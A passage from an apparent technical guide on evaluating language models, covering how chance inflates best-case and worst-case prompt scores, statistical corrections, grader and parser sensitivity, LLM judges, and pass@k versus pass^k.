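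To predict performance on new questions, the interval should be calculated by resampling whole questions, with all their runs. A common mistake is to treat five runs of 99 questions as 495 independent results, which in this study made the interval about half as wide as it should be. Zhou and colleagues resampled whole questions and found that 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

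### How chance produces a best and a worst prompt

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% under each of 20 prompts, so the wording makes no difference at all. A tester tries each prompt on its own 100 questions. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, and the lowest lies equally far below it. For a model that isn't sensitive to wording, the tester should therefore expect a best score near 87.5% and a worst near 72.5%, a spread of 15 points.

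Adding prompts widens the gap, because each prompt is another chance for an extreme score. The table gives the expected extremes, in percent, for the same model.

| Number of prompts | Expected best | Expected worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.7 | 75.3 |
| 10 | 86.2 | 73.8 |
| 20 | 87.5 | 72.5 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 71.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 70.0 |

A vendor that tried 100 prompts on its own model and 5 on an identical rival would report a lead of more than 5 points. If some prompts really work better than others, the extra ones widen the gap further. Models must therefore be tested under the same number of conditions, and preferably the same ones.

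Even then, chance doesn't affect all models equally. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model at 50% accuracy and about 2 points for one at 95%. Over 20 prompts, chance raises the first model's ceiling by about 9 points and the second's by about 4, and lowers their floors by similar amounts. Raw ceilings therefore understate the gap between these two models, and raw floors overstate it.

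Testing every prompt on the same questions, as most testers do, makes the band narrower. An easy set of questions raises all 20 scores together, which moves the best and the worst without pushing them apart. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a model of correlated scores that expresses this. Adapted to prompts, it gives

score of prompt i = μ + SE × (√ρ × Z + √(1−ρ) × εᵢ),

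where μ is the true accuracy, SE the standard error, and ρ the correlation between the scores of any two prompts. Z is luck that all the prompts share, and εᵢ is luck that affects only prompt i. The shared part drops out of the difference between two prompts, so chance alone produces a spread that is √(1−ρ) times as large as with separate questions. Zhou and colleagues measured a median correlation of 0.744 between runs on the same problem. If prompts that make no real difference were correlated to the same degree, the expected best and worst of 20 would be about 83.8% and 76.2%. The spread from chance falls from 15 points to about 7.5, which is still more than many of the leads between current models.

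Yang and Chen applied their model to companies that privately test several versions of an AI model and publish the best score. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 in this way on a public comparison platform before one release. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated tries need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

A tester should calculate ρ on the same score that the comparison uses, because ρ can be very different on another measure. In one family of small models, pairs of models had a correlation of 0.90 across individual answers but only 0.46 on the score used for ranking. That score gave two benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller benchmark, on which the models agreed less, accounted for 91% of the score's variance.

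#### The winning prompt often changes

If several prompts score nearly the same, a new sample of questions will often change which one scores highest. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge. They drew five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions, and scored three small open models on every sample with all 20 prompts.

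Even with 200 questions, the five samples had three to five different winning prompts for each model and test. For Mistral on general knowledge, every sample had a different winner. The rest of the ranking was often much steadier. For Qwen on the same test, rankings from different samples had an average correlation of 0.862, but only one of the ten pairs of samples had the same best prompt.

Bad prompts stayed near the bottom, and most changes in rank were among prompts with similar averages. The tests were therefore more reliable for ruling out bad prompts than for picking the best one. Choosing the wrong prompt among those with similar averages does little harm in deployment. Reporting the top prompt's score as the model's best-case score is a larger problem, because that score is partly luck.

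#### Picking the best result for each question

Luck affects best-case scores more when a tester picks the best result for each question separately. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this bias on 16 benchmarks for an oracle that picks the best of 21 models for each question. The same calculation applies when a tester picks the best prompt wording for each question.

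The team ran every model ten times on every question. A naive oracle takes the model with the most correct answers out of ten and counts its success rate as achievable. Some of those models were merely lucky in those ten runs. In a simplified case where all the models are equally good, Fowler and colleagues give the excess as approximately

σ × √(2 log L / G),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's result, L the number of models and G the number of runs. The excess therefore grows slowly as the tester adds candidates and shrinks as the tester adds runs.

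The naive oracle was on average 1.2% higher than the team's corrected estimates, and at most 8.7% higher. On 14 of the 16 benchmarks, the difference was less than one percentage point. The exceptions were BigCodeBench, where the naive figure was 53.6 and the corrected one 49.1, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 50.4 and 48.9. On both benchmarks, even the best single model failed most tasks. If a model always passes or always fails a question, chance has no effect, so easy benchmarks show little bias. The team extrapolated the corrected figures from ten runs, although its simulations suggested that the simplest extrapolation curve needs about 50.

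Any-condition-correct scores are even higher because they count every lucky success. Fowler and colleagues estimate that if all 21 models tried each BigCodeBench problem once, at least one of them would solve 66.7% of the problems. Always picking the model most likely to succeed would solve 49.1%. Gaining the other 17.6 points would require a perfect way of checking the answers.

### Correcting the extremes

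#### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The simplest correction is to split the questions at random into two halves. The tester uses the first half to find the best prompt and reports that prompt's score on the second half. Luck in the first half affects which prompt wins but not the winner's score on the second half. In the example of 20 equal prompts, the reported score would be 80% on average instead of 87.5%. The same method corrects the worst-case score if the tester looks for the worst prompt instead of the best.

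Splitting the questions leaves fewer in each half, so the tester is more likely to pick a prompt that is good but not the best, and the second score has a wider error bar. On average, the raw maximum is at or above the true ceiling and the split score is at or below it, so reporting both gives a rough range. For the floor, the raw minimum tends to be too low and the split score too high. Repeating the split many times and averaging the results makes the estimate depend less on any one division of the questions.

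In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ways of reporting the result of an automated prompt search, using eleven open models and questions in mathematics and law. The raw best score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method.

However, much of that gap comes not from luck but from averaging the reference over all the shortlisted prompts, with weights that barely favour the better ones. At the setting used, a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 10% more weight. The gap of 0.7 to 0.9 points between the raw best score and the result of repeated half-splits is a better measure of the luck. SIREN, the paper's own method, estimates the weighted average, so at this setting it gives a poor estimate of the best case.

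Picking the top model from a leaderboard creates the same bias as picking the top prompt. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ranked models on half of each of 14 benchmarks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. The team also developed a correction that does not require giving up half the questions:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions, somewhat smaller than the full set, allowing repeats. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, the sample has 268.
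2. Rank the models again on this sample.
3. Note how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and scale it down to match the size of the full benchmark.
5. Subtract the result from the published winning score.

When the team applied this correction to the first halves, the average error fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, it lowered the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point difference is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. On a 50-task instruction-following test, the correction was 3.86 points. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

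A tester could also apply this procedure to prompts by treating 20 prompts for one model as 20 entries, then correcting the top score to get a ceiling and the bottom score to get a floor. Xu and colleagues warn that the correction can leave some bias, or remove too much, when the real differences are about as large as the chance errors. Differences between prompts will often be about that size.

#### Reporting a low quantile

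The minimum score keeps falling as a tester adds prompts, but a quantile stabilizes. The 5% quantile is the score that the worst 5% of prompts fall at or below. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using it to measure what a consumer product can offer someone who knows nothing about writing prompts, and using the 95% quantile to measure what an expert could achieve.

A quantile must be estimated from enough prompts. By their definition, the 5% quantile of 20 prompts is the lowest score, while with 100 prompts it is the fifth lowest. Using a quantile also doesn't remove chance errors from the individual scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80% under every prompt and the standard error is 4 points, the measured 5% quantile will be about 73.4%.

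To remove that part, a tester can compare the variation between prompts with the variation that chance would produce. If the errors are independent of the true differences, then

(true standard deviation)² = (observed standard deviation)² − (standard error)².

If the prompt scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and chance alone would produce 4, the true standard deviation is √(5² − 4²) = 3. Assuming a bell curve around 80%, the 5% quantile is then about 75%, instead of the 72% that the uncorrected figure gives. If the observed variation is no larger than the chance variation, the test gives no evidence that wording matters. When all the prompts use the same questions, the standard error in this formula should be multiplied by √(1−ρ) to exclude the chance variation they share.

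#### How many conditions to draw

A tester who wants to find bad conditions has to draw enough of them. If a fraction q of all possible conditions counts as bad, then the chance that n random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 59 independent random draws, there is a 95% chance of including at least one condition from the worst 5%, since the chance of missing them every time is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 0.048. The table gives the number of draws needed for other fractions.

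| Worst fraction of conditions | Draws for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A random sample of 20 prompts has only a 64% chance of including at least one of the worst 5%. A worst-case score based on three or four prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is steady.

The formula assumes that the test conditions are drawn randomly and independently from those that will occur in deployment. Fifty-nine paraphrases written by one language model may all lack the typing errors and half-finished sentences of real customers, in which case the 95% applies to such paraphrases and not to customers' requests. The formula also gives the chance of including a bad condition, not of recognising it. If each score has a large error, a harmless prompt may get the lowest score by chance.

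### Estimating many prompts from few answers

Testing 59 conditions on 500 questions takes 29,500 answers per model. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the scores of many prompts from a small fraction of the prompt-question pairs. It works because the relative difficulty of questions is much the same across prompts, so each answer also gives information about other prompts.

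1. The tester lays out a grid with one row for each prompt and one column for each question, and sets a budget of answers to collect.
2. The method picks which cells to fill. It repeatedly takes a prompt with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with a question that also has few answers. This keeps the sample balanced, so that no prompt happens to get only easy questions.
3. The model under test answers those questions with those prompts, and the grader marks each answer right or wrong.
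4. The method fits a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. In the basic version, each prompt i has a quality θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).
5. The fitted model predicts the probability of success in every empty cell. A prompt's estimated score is the sum of its actual marks and its predicted probabilities, divided by the number of questions.
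6. The method sorts the estimated scores and reads off the median and the other quantiles.

For example, suppose the tester tries a prompt on 10 of 100 questions and the model gets 7 right. If the fitted probabilities for the other 90 questions add up to 67.5, the prompt's estimated score is (7 + 67.5) / 100, or 74.5%. The raw score of 70% would be too low if the ten questions were harder than average.

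More advanced versions predict a prompt's quality from features of its text, such as its line breaks or a numerical summary of its meaning, so data from similar prompts can improve the estimate for a prompt with few answers. On 100 templates for MMLU, the broad knowledge test, PromptEval estimated quantiles accurately with as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. It needed only 200 answers, about 1% of the grid, to estimate the median. The extremes were harder to estimate and usually needed more answers, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a best-case or worst-case score.

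The basic version also assumes that a better prompt is better for every question. Two prompts can each score 75% and fail on different questions, as in the four-question example. PromptEval could estimate both scores correctly, but it would miss that the prompts fail on different questions. It therefore works for the best and worst single condition, but not for any-condition-correct or all-conditions-correct scores. It also doesn't remove the bias from picking a winner. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, PromptEval with a completely filled grid produced the same inflated best score as taking the maximum.

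*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different question, how many prompts a tester needs for a trustworthy average. The tester first sets an acceptable error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, with suggested values of 0.01 (one percentage point) and 0.1. The tester then defines the set of allowed variations and runs one cheap reference model on 100 of them, drawn at random. The mean and variance of these 100 scores are treated as the true values.

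Next, the tester draws many subsets of each size n from the 100 and calculates how far each subset's mean and variance are from the true values. The required number of prompts is the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of these differences is at most 0.01. The tester then draws that many prompts at random, runs every model on them, and reports the distribution of scores.

Lior and colleagues found that the required number of prompts differed between benchmarks and models. A small Llama model needed at least as many prompts as a much larger one from the same family, so the number found with the cheaper model was a safe estimate for the more expensive one. When they tested five leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ranges of scores often overlapped so much that no model was clearly best.

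In practice, the recipe checks only the mean. With accuracies on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 4 points is a variance of only 0.0016, so an error limit of 0.01 on the variance is almost impossible to exceed. The recipe also makes the required number of prompts look smaller, because subsets of a fixed 100 prompts have to approach the full 100 as they grow. With the same standard deviation, it gives about 39 prompts, whereas a tester drawing from an unlimited supply would need about 61. A number that is sufficient for the mean is not necessarily sufficient for the floor, for which the 59-draw calculation is the better guide.

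### How often the reported leader is the best model

After estimating each model's ceiling and floor, the tester still has to decide whether the top-ranked model is really the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests this with simulated data that imitate the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Because the data are simulated, the best model is known. When prompts were repeatedly resampled, the reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. "Prompt" here appears to mean a test question rather than a way of wording one, so these figures reflect only the chance selection of questions. Different wordings would add to the uncertainty.

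Even if the reported winner is not the true best model half the time, choosing it isn't necessarily a bad decision. When many models have almost the same accuracy, the reported winner may be only a fraction of a point worse than the true best. The result is a reason to distrust claims of first place, but it doesn't measure how much a buyer loses by believing them.

The paper's remedy is to report a set of models that could plausibly be the best, using an established statistical method called multiple comparisons with the best. The method compares each model's results with its rivals' on the same questions. It resamples the questions many times to estimate how large the differences could be by chance, then sets a threshold that is stricter when more models are compared. A model leaves the set only if it trails some rival by more than that threshold. In the paper's tests, the 95% sets contained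 the true best model at least 95% of the time, but they were large, with 8 to 35 models.

Such sets can be small when there are enough data. An earlier method, from *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), narrowed the set to one model on Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote between pairs of answers. More recent benchmark results are usually less decisive. Xu and colleagues group models whose plausible ranks overlap, and the top group had more than one model on 12 of their 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it had 13.

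The tester needs one set of test conditions for the best-case score and another for the worst-case score. For each resample, the tester should draw whole questions and keep every model's answers to them under every condition, then select the best and worst conditions again and recalculate both scores for each model. Reusing the original conditions would leave out the uncertainty about which condition is best. Du and colleagues found up to five different winning conditions across five samples, which suggests how large that uncertainty can be.

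## Telling a weak model from a faulty grader

A model's worst-case score can be low because the model answered badly under some condition, or because the grader marked its good answers wrong. A buyer needs to know which, since replacing a bad marking rule is much cheaper than replacing a model. Researchers who study multiple-choice tests agree that the way a tester collects and marks answers can move scores by tens of points, but they disagree about how much scores still vary with the prompt once the marking is sound.

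### Reading an answer from text or from probabilities

In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and a program called a parser searches the text for the chosen letter or number. In likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, and the tester treats the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If x is the question and option aᵢ consists of the tokens aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂ and so on, the option's score is

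ℓᵢ = the sum over j of log p(aᵢⱼ | x, the tokens of aᵢ before j).

Every additional token lowers this sum, so raw scores can favour short options, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out. Testers often correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, which can change which option scores highest. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The first option has the higher sum (−1.61 against −2.77), but the second has the higher average per token (−0.69 against −1.61).

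The tester also has to decide whether the prompt lists the answer options. If it lists them with letters, the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. Otherwise, the tester compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. Leaving the options out works badly for a question like "Which of the following statements is false?", because the model processes each statement without the others.

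*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for likelihood scoring because no parser can misread the answer and the score doesn't depend on random choices of words. These advantages help when comparing models in a laboratory, but most products use the text that a model writes, so a low score under likelihood scoring may not mean poor performance in deployment.

Generation scoring also needs a rule for answers that the parser can't read. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) counts them as wrong. Dropping them would inflate the score of a model that gives unreadable answers to the hardest questions. But when they are counted as wrong, the score doesn't separate formatting errors from gaps in knowledge.

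### One test run in 26 ways

In the single-author August preprint *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 open models on the same 3,679 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered every question under 26 configurations. In 24 of them, the model generated an answer of at most eight tokens. These configurations combined six orders of the options with four prompt templates, three with letter labels and one with digits. The other two didn't show the model the options and instead scored the likelihood of each full answer text, averaged per token.

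The table gives the highest and lowest scores, in percent, of five of the models, with their ranks among all 12.

| Model | Highest | Rank | Lowest | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.6 | 1 | 30.6 | 9 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2 | 4 | 52.0 | 2 |
| gemma4-12b | 81.0 | 5 | 28.4 | 12 |
| qwen3-14b | 80.4 | 6 | 55.9 | 1 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 66.1 | 10 | 47.6 | 4 |

gemma4-31b's best-case score is 8.2 points higher than qwen3-14b's, but its worst-case score is 25.3 points lower, which looks like a large reversal. All four Gemma models have worst-case scores close to the 25% that guessing would give.

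The Gemma models' worst-case scores almost certainly come from likelihood scoring. Parupudi attributes the lowest score in the study, gemma4-12b's 28.4%, to that method. The tables make the same explanation very likely for gemma4-31b, whose lowest score was 30.6%. With the options in their original order, it answered the same 41.2% of questions correctly under all four generation templates, so it scored at least 41.2% under each. Reordering the options changed its score by little more than a point in each letter template, so reordering alone is very unlikely to have lowered it to 30.6%. It ranked ninth and tenth under the two likelihood configurations.

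A deployer who reads generated text never encounters those two configurations. Removing them raises gemma4-31b's worst-case score, but not enough to end the reversal. In one of the six configurations that label the options with digits, qwen3-14b came first with 60.1% and the runner-up scored 52.5%, so gemma4-31b scored at most 52.5%. The reversal disappears if the options are always labeled with letters.

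| Configurations | gemma4-31b's lowest | qwen3-14b's lowest |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 30.6 | 55.9 |
| The 24 with generated answers | at most 52.5 | at least 55.9 |
| The 18 of those with letter labels | 74.2 | at most 73.7 |

Both models scored highest with letter labels, so gemma4-31b's best-case score is 8.2 points higher than qwen3-14b's in all three rows. A firm that labels options with letters would therefore get best-case and worst-case scores no lower with gemma4-31b, but a firm whose forms use digits has reason to prefer qwen3-14b.

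It is unclear why digits hurt gemma4-31b so much, since it answers the same questions well with letters. The parser for the digit template accepts only a standalone number from 1 to 4. If the model replied with a letter, or spelled out the answer and ran into the eight-token limit, it got no credit. The parser could also mistake a number in the answer's text for a choice, such as reading the "4" in "4 metres" as option 4. Parupudi's released records include a count of unreadable answers for each question, but the paper doesn't use these counts to separate unreadable answers from wrong ones.

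Parupudi concludes that choosing a harness amounts to choosing a winner, since four different models come first under some configuration. The margins make this claim much weaker. llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b win one likelihood configuration each, by one question and three questions out of 3,679. gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b win all 24 configurations with generated answers. qwen3-14b wins all six that label the options with digits, and gemma4-31b wins 16 of the 18 that use letters, losing the other two to qwen3-14b by 10 and 22 questions. A deployer who knows whether its software will use digits or letters therefore has only one serious candidate for first place, or at most two that are nearly level.

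Another of the paper's results is close to inevitable. Parupudi finds that neighbouring models tie on stable questions, meaning those where each model's result was the same in all 26 configurations. On average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbours comes from other questions. A stable question can separate two models only if one gets it right all 26 times and the other gets it wrong all 26 times. If gemma4-31b gets a question right in all 24 generated configurations and its rival never does, the question still counts as unstable if gemma4-31b misses it even once under likelihood scoring. For the top two models, only 75 of the 3,679 questions are stable. The tie is therefore poor evidence that neighbouring models are equally good, and Parupudi does not claim that they are.

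### Replacing the marking rule with a model

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, had already argued that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and marked most of the answers twice. The first time, they used conventional methods, which for multiple-choice questions meant likelihood scoring. The second time, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash read the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

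For each pair of templates, the team calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models. The table gives the average rank correlation over all pairs for each of the two marking methods, using the same models. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers. It gives the share of questions that model got right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

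| Benchmark | Models | Conventional marking | Model as grader | Same result under all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, changing the grader removed nearly all the disagreement between templates. Gemma-2, a small open model, had scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template. With the model grader, it averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. Twelve scores with that average and standard deviation cannot include one below about 88%, so Gemma-2's lowest score rose by more than 60 points without any change to the model. The scores of two older models also varied less. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average rose from 37% to 56% and its standard deviation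 fell from 14 points to 2, which suggests that the conventional method had been missing correct answers.

The result on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, is much less reassuring. A correlation of 0.50 still leaves a lot of disagreement about the order of the four open models. Including the three commercial models raises the correlation to 0.90, but a wide range of ability makes rankings look stable, as in the study by Lunardi and colleagues. The four-model figure is the better guide to choosing among models of similar ability.

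A model grader isn't always necessary. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional method extracts the final expression and uses algebra software to check whether it equals the correct one, so it accepts equivalent forms. Its rankings were as stable as the model grader's.

Hua and colleagues and Parupudi both find that likelihood scoring produces very low worst-case scores, but their results differ when the generated text is graded instead. Four of the 12 multiple-choice templates used by Hua and colleagues label the options with numbers, yet Gemma-2's score on ARC-Challenge hardly changed. In Parupudi's study, gemma4-31b scored at least 36 points lower with digits in one configuration. The strict parser and the eight-token limit may explain the difference. But the studies used different Gemma models and mostly different questions, so only regrading Parupudi's answers would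 settle it.

### Why a stable average can hide unstable answers

In the four-question example, the model scored 75% under both prompts but missed a different question under each. More generally, if a change of prompt turns u wrong answers into right ones and d right answers into wrong ones on a test of N questions, then

change in the score = (u − d)/N, while share of answers that changed = (u + d)/N.

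A small standard deviation across templates shows that the gains and losses roughly cancel, but there could be few or many of them.

The human marking measures the changes directly. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 48% of the questions, and consistently right or consistently wrong on the other 52%. Only the questions with mixed results count towards the any-condition-correct score but not the all-conditions-correct score, so the two scores are 48 points apart. The same calculation gives 14 points on ARC-Challenge and 32 on MATH, where the students marked GPT-4.1-mini.

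Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that the template has minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for a leaderboard that gives each model one average, but it describes GPQA poorly for someone with a single question, whose answer would depend on the wording about half the time. The 48% comes from only 50 questions, so it is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but even 34% would be a large share.

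The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the unstable answers. A model that gives two options nearly equal probability may still switch between them after any small change to the prompt. In that case the instability indicates that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and a better wording won't help much.

### When the grader is itself sensitive to wording

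Using a language model as the grader, or "LLM judge", adds another prompt to write. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the grader agreed almost perfectly with people on multiple-choice answers. Agreement was much lower on NarrativeQA, which asks for short free-form answers about stories, but people also agreed less with one another there. The choice of grader also mattered on ARC-Challenge, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it marked its own answers, compared with 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini marked them.

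Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how far graders depend on their own instructions. They gave 880 items to 25 model graders, each item with two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. Every grader saw each instruction twice. A grader that changes its verdict when it sees the same words again is simply inconsistent, so the team subtracts this from the effect of rewording:

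cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings.

If a grader repeats its own verdict on 97% of items under the same wording and keeps it on 92% under the other wording, rewording lowers agreement by 5 points. This subtraction doesn't work for very inconsistent graders. If a grader agrees with itself only 60% of the time, its agreement can't fall much further, so rewording appears to have almost no effect. The team therefore draws no conclusion when agreement between repeats is below 90%.

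Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the threshold the team had set for a meaningful effect. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when graders rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. Testers can therefore expect a grader to give more stable marks when it answers a narrow question, such as whether an answer matches a reference, than when it gives a rating. Larger graders from the same family were not reliably more stable.

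An earlier version of JudgeSense also had a faulty prompt that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every grader look less stable than it was. The check for paraphrases that change the question also applies to the grader's prompts.

Unstable verdicts can change which model wins. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ranked four models under five wordings of the grader's prompt. The order never changed for one set of dialogue questions. But when the grader judged the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a reading test, the rankings agreed little between wordings (Kendall's τ averaged 0.18), and three of the four changes of wording produced a new leader. With 100 answers per task, close scores and sampling error probably contributed to this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one grader kept its majority verdict under a second wording on eight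 of ten questions and another did so on seven, but ten questions are too few to establish a rate.

Subasic and colleagues suggest prompting the grader with five different wordings and keeping a verdict only if more than half of them agree on it. On three datasets with human marks, the kept verdicts matched those marks better than the average of all five did. Part of the gain must come from dropping the hardest cases, because only 59% of items reached a majority on tasks with more than two possible marks.

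#### A safety benchmark marked in 12 ways

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) studied HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful help. Six models answered each request once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked every answer as harmful or not harmful, under 12 prompts that used the same definition of harm. In some prompts, its instructions were to go through the answer claim by claim, and in others to give one overall judgement. Half of the prompts also gave it the role of a safety expert.

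The table gives the lowest and highest share of answers marked harmful for each model, in percent.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

The answers stayed the same, so the whole range comes from the grader. Most of it came from small differences in phrasing, since grading prompts of the same type could move DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by 20.1 points. Much of the effect comes from copyright requests, whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. All 12 grading prompts define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour, a definition that is hard to apply to a paraphrased song lyric.

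The ranking varied much less across prompts than the rates did. Kendall's τ between prompts averaged 0.89, and the table has the models in the same order for the best and worst cases. The changes in rank were among models in the middle. Zhang reports that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places between at least two prompts in 83.6% of random resamples of the requests. But 12 prompts give two similar models many chances to swap, and in the actual results Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the higher harmful rate under only two prompts, by 1.8 and 0.2 points.

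Using the same grader prompt for every model therefore keeps comparisons fairly reliable, unless the models' scores are close, but it doesn't make an absolute limit reliable. If a firm rejects any model with more than 20% harmful answers, DeepSeek V3 passes under some grader prompts and fails under others. Zhang had no human grades to show which prompts were right, and the grader was also one of the six models tested.

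### Regrading the answers at the floor

A tester who finds a low worst-case score can check the grading before blaming the model, but only if they have kept the evidence. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* stores the full prompt, the raw output, the answer the parser extracted and whether the parser succeeded, which is enough to regrade everything without rerunning the models.

1. Read the failures in the model's worst condition, or a random sample of about 50 if there are too many. Sort them into wrong answers, correct answers that the grader missed, answers that were cut off or missing, and questions that the prompt had made unanswerable. Read some answers marked correct as well, since a parser can also give credit by accident.
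2. Choose a second marking method that fails in different ways from the first. After a strict parser, this could be a model grader that sees the correct answer, or a person. For likelihood scoring there is no text to regrade, so the tester has to run the condition again with generated answers or leave it out.
3. Check the second method. Have people mark a sample without knowing which model or condition each answer came from. If the grader is a model, repeat its verdicts with the same prompt and with a reworded one.
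4. Regrade every answer from every model under every condition. Regrading only the failures can only raise scores, and regrading only one model favours it.
5. Find the lowest score again for each model. It may now belong to a different condition. Then check whether the models still have opposite orders at the two ends.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the two invented models from the start take a 100-question test, and 45 of model A's 60 failures under prompt 3 are correct answers that the parser could not read because they were written as full sentences. Regrading changes the other scores only slightly.

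| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first marking | 90 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Model A, regraded | 90 | 74 | 85 | 74 |
| Model B, first marking | 78 | 75 | 72 | 72 |
| Model B, regraded | 79 | 75 | 73 | 73 |

Model A's worst prompt is now prompt 2, and its floor is about the same as B's. A still leads by 11 points on the ceiling, so there is no longer a reversal and A is the better choice. If just 20 of the 60 failures had been correct answers, A's floor would have been 60 and the reversal would have remained.

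A format failure can be a real failure for some deployers. If an insurer's claims software accepts only a single digit and the model writes a sentence, the software can't process the claim, however good the sentence is. The insurer should keep the strict score as the model's worst-case score while it has that software, and use the regraded score to estimate how much a more tolerant parser would help.

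## Success at least once and success every time

When the prompt, harness and grader stay the same, a model's best and worst cases depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Models can rank in the opposite order on these two measures.

### Calculating both scores from repeated runs

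Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on every run, independently of the other runs. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for this task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If p is 0.8, pass@3 is 0.992 and pass^3 is 0.512. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both scores equal the average success rate.

Nobody knows p in advance. A tester can run the task n times, count c successes, and work out what would have happened with only k of those runs. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs out of n. C(n−c, k) of these groups contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates are therefore

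pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, k) is zero if a is smaller than k. Chen and colleagues introduced the first estimator in 2021 with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The second came with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in 2024. Both need at least k runs per task, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

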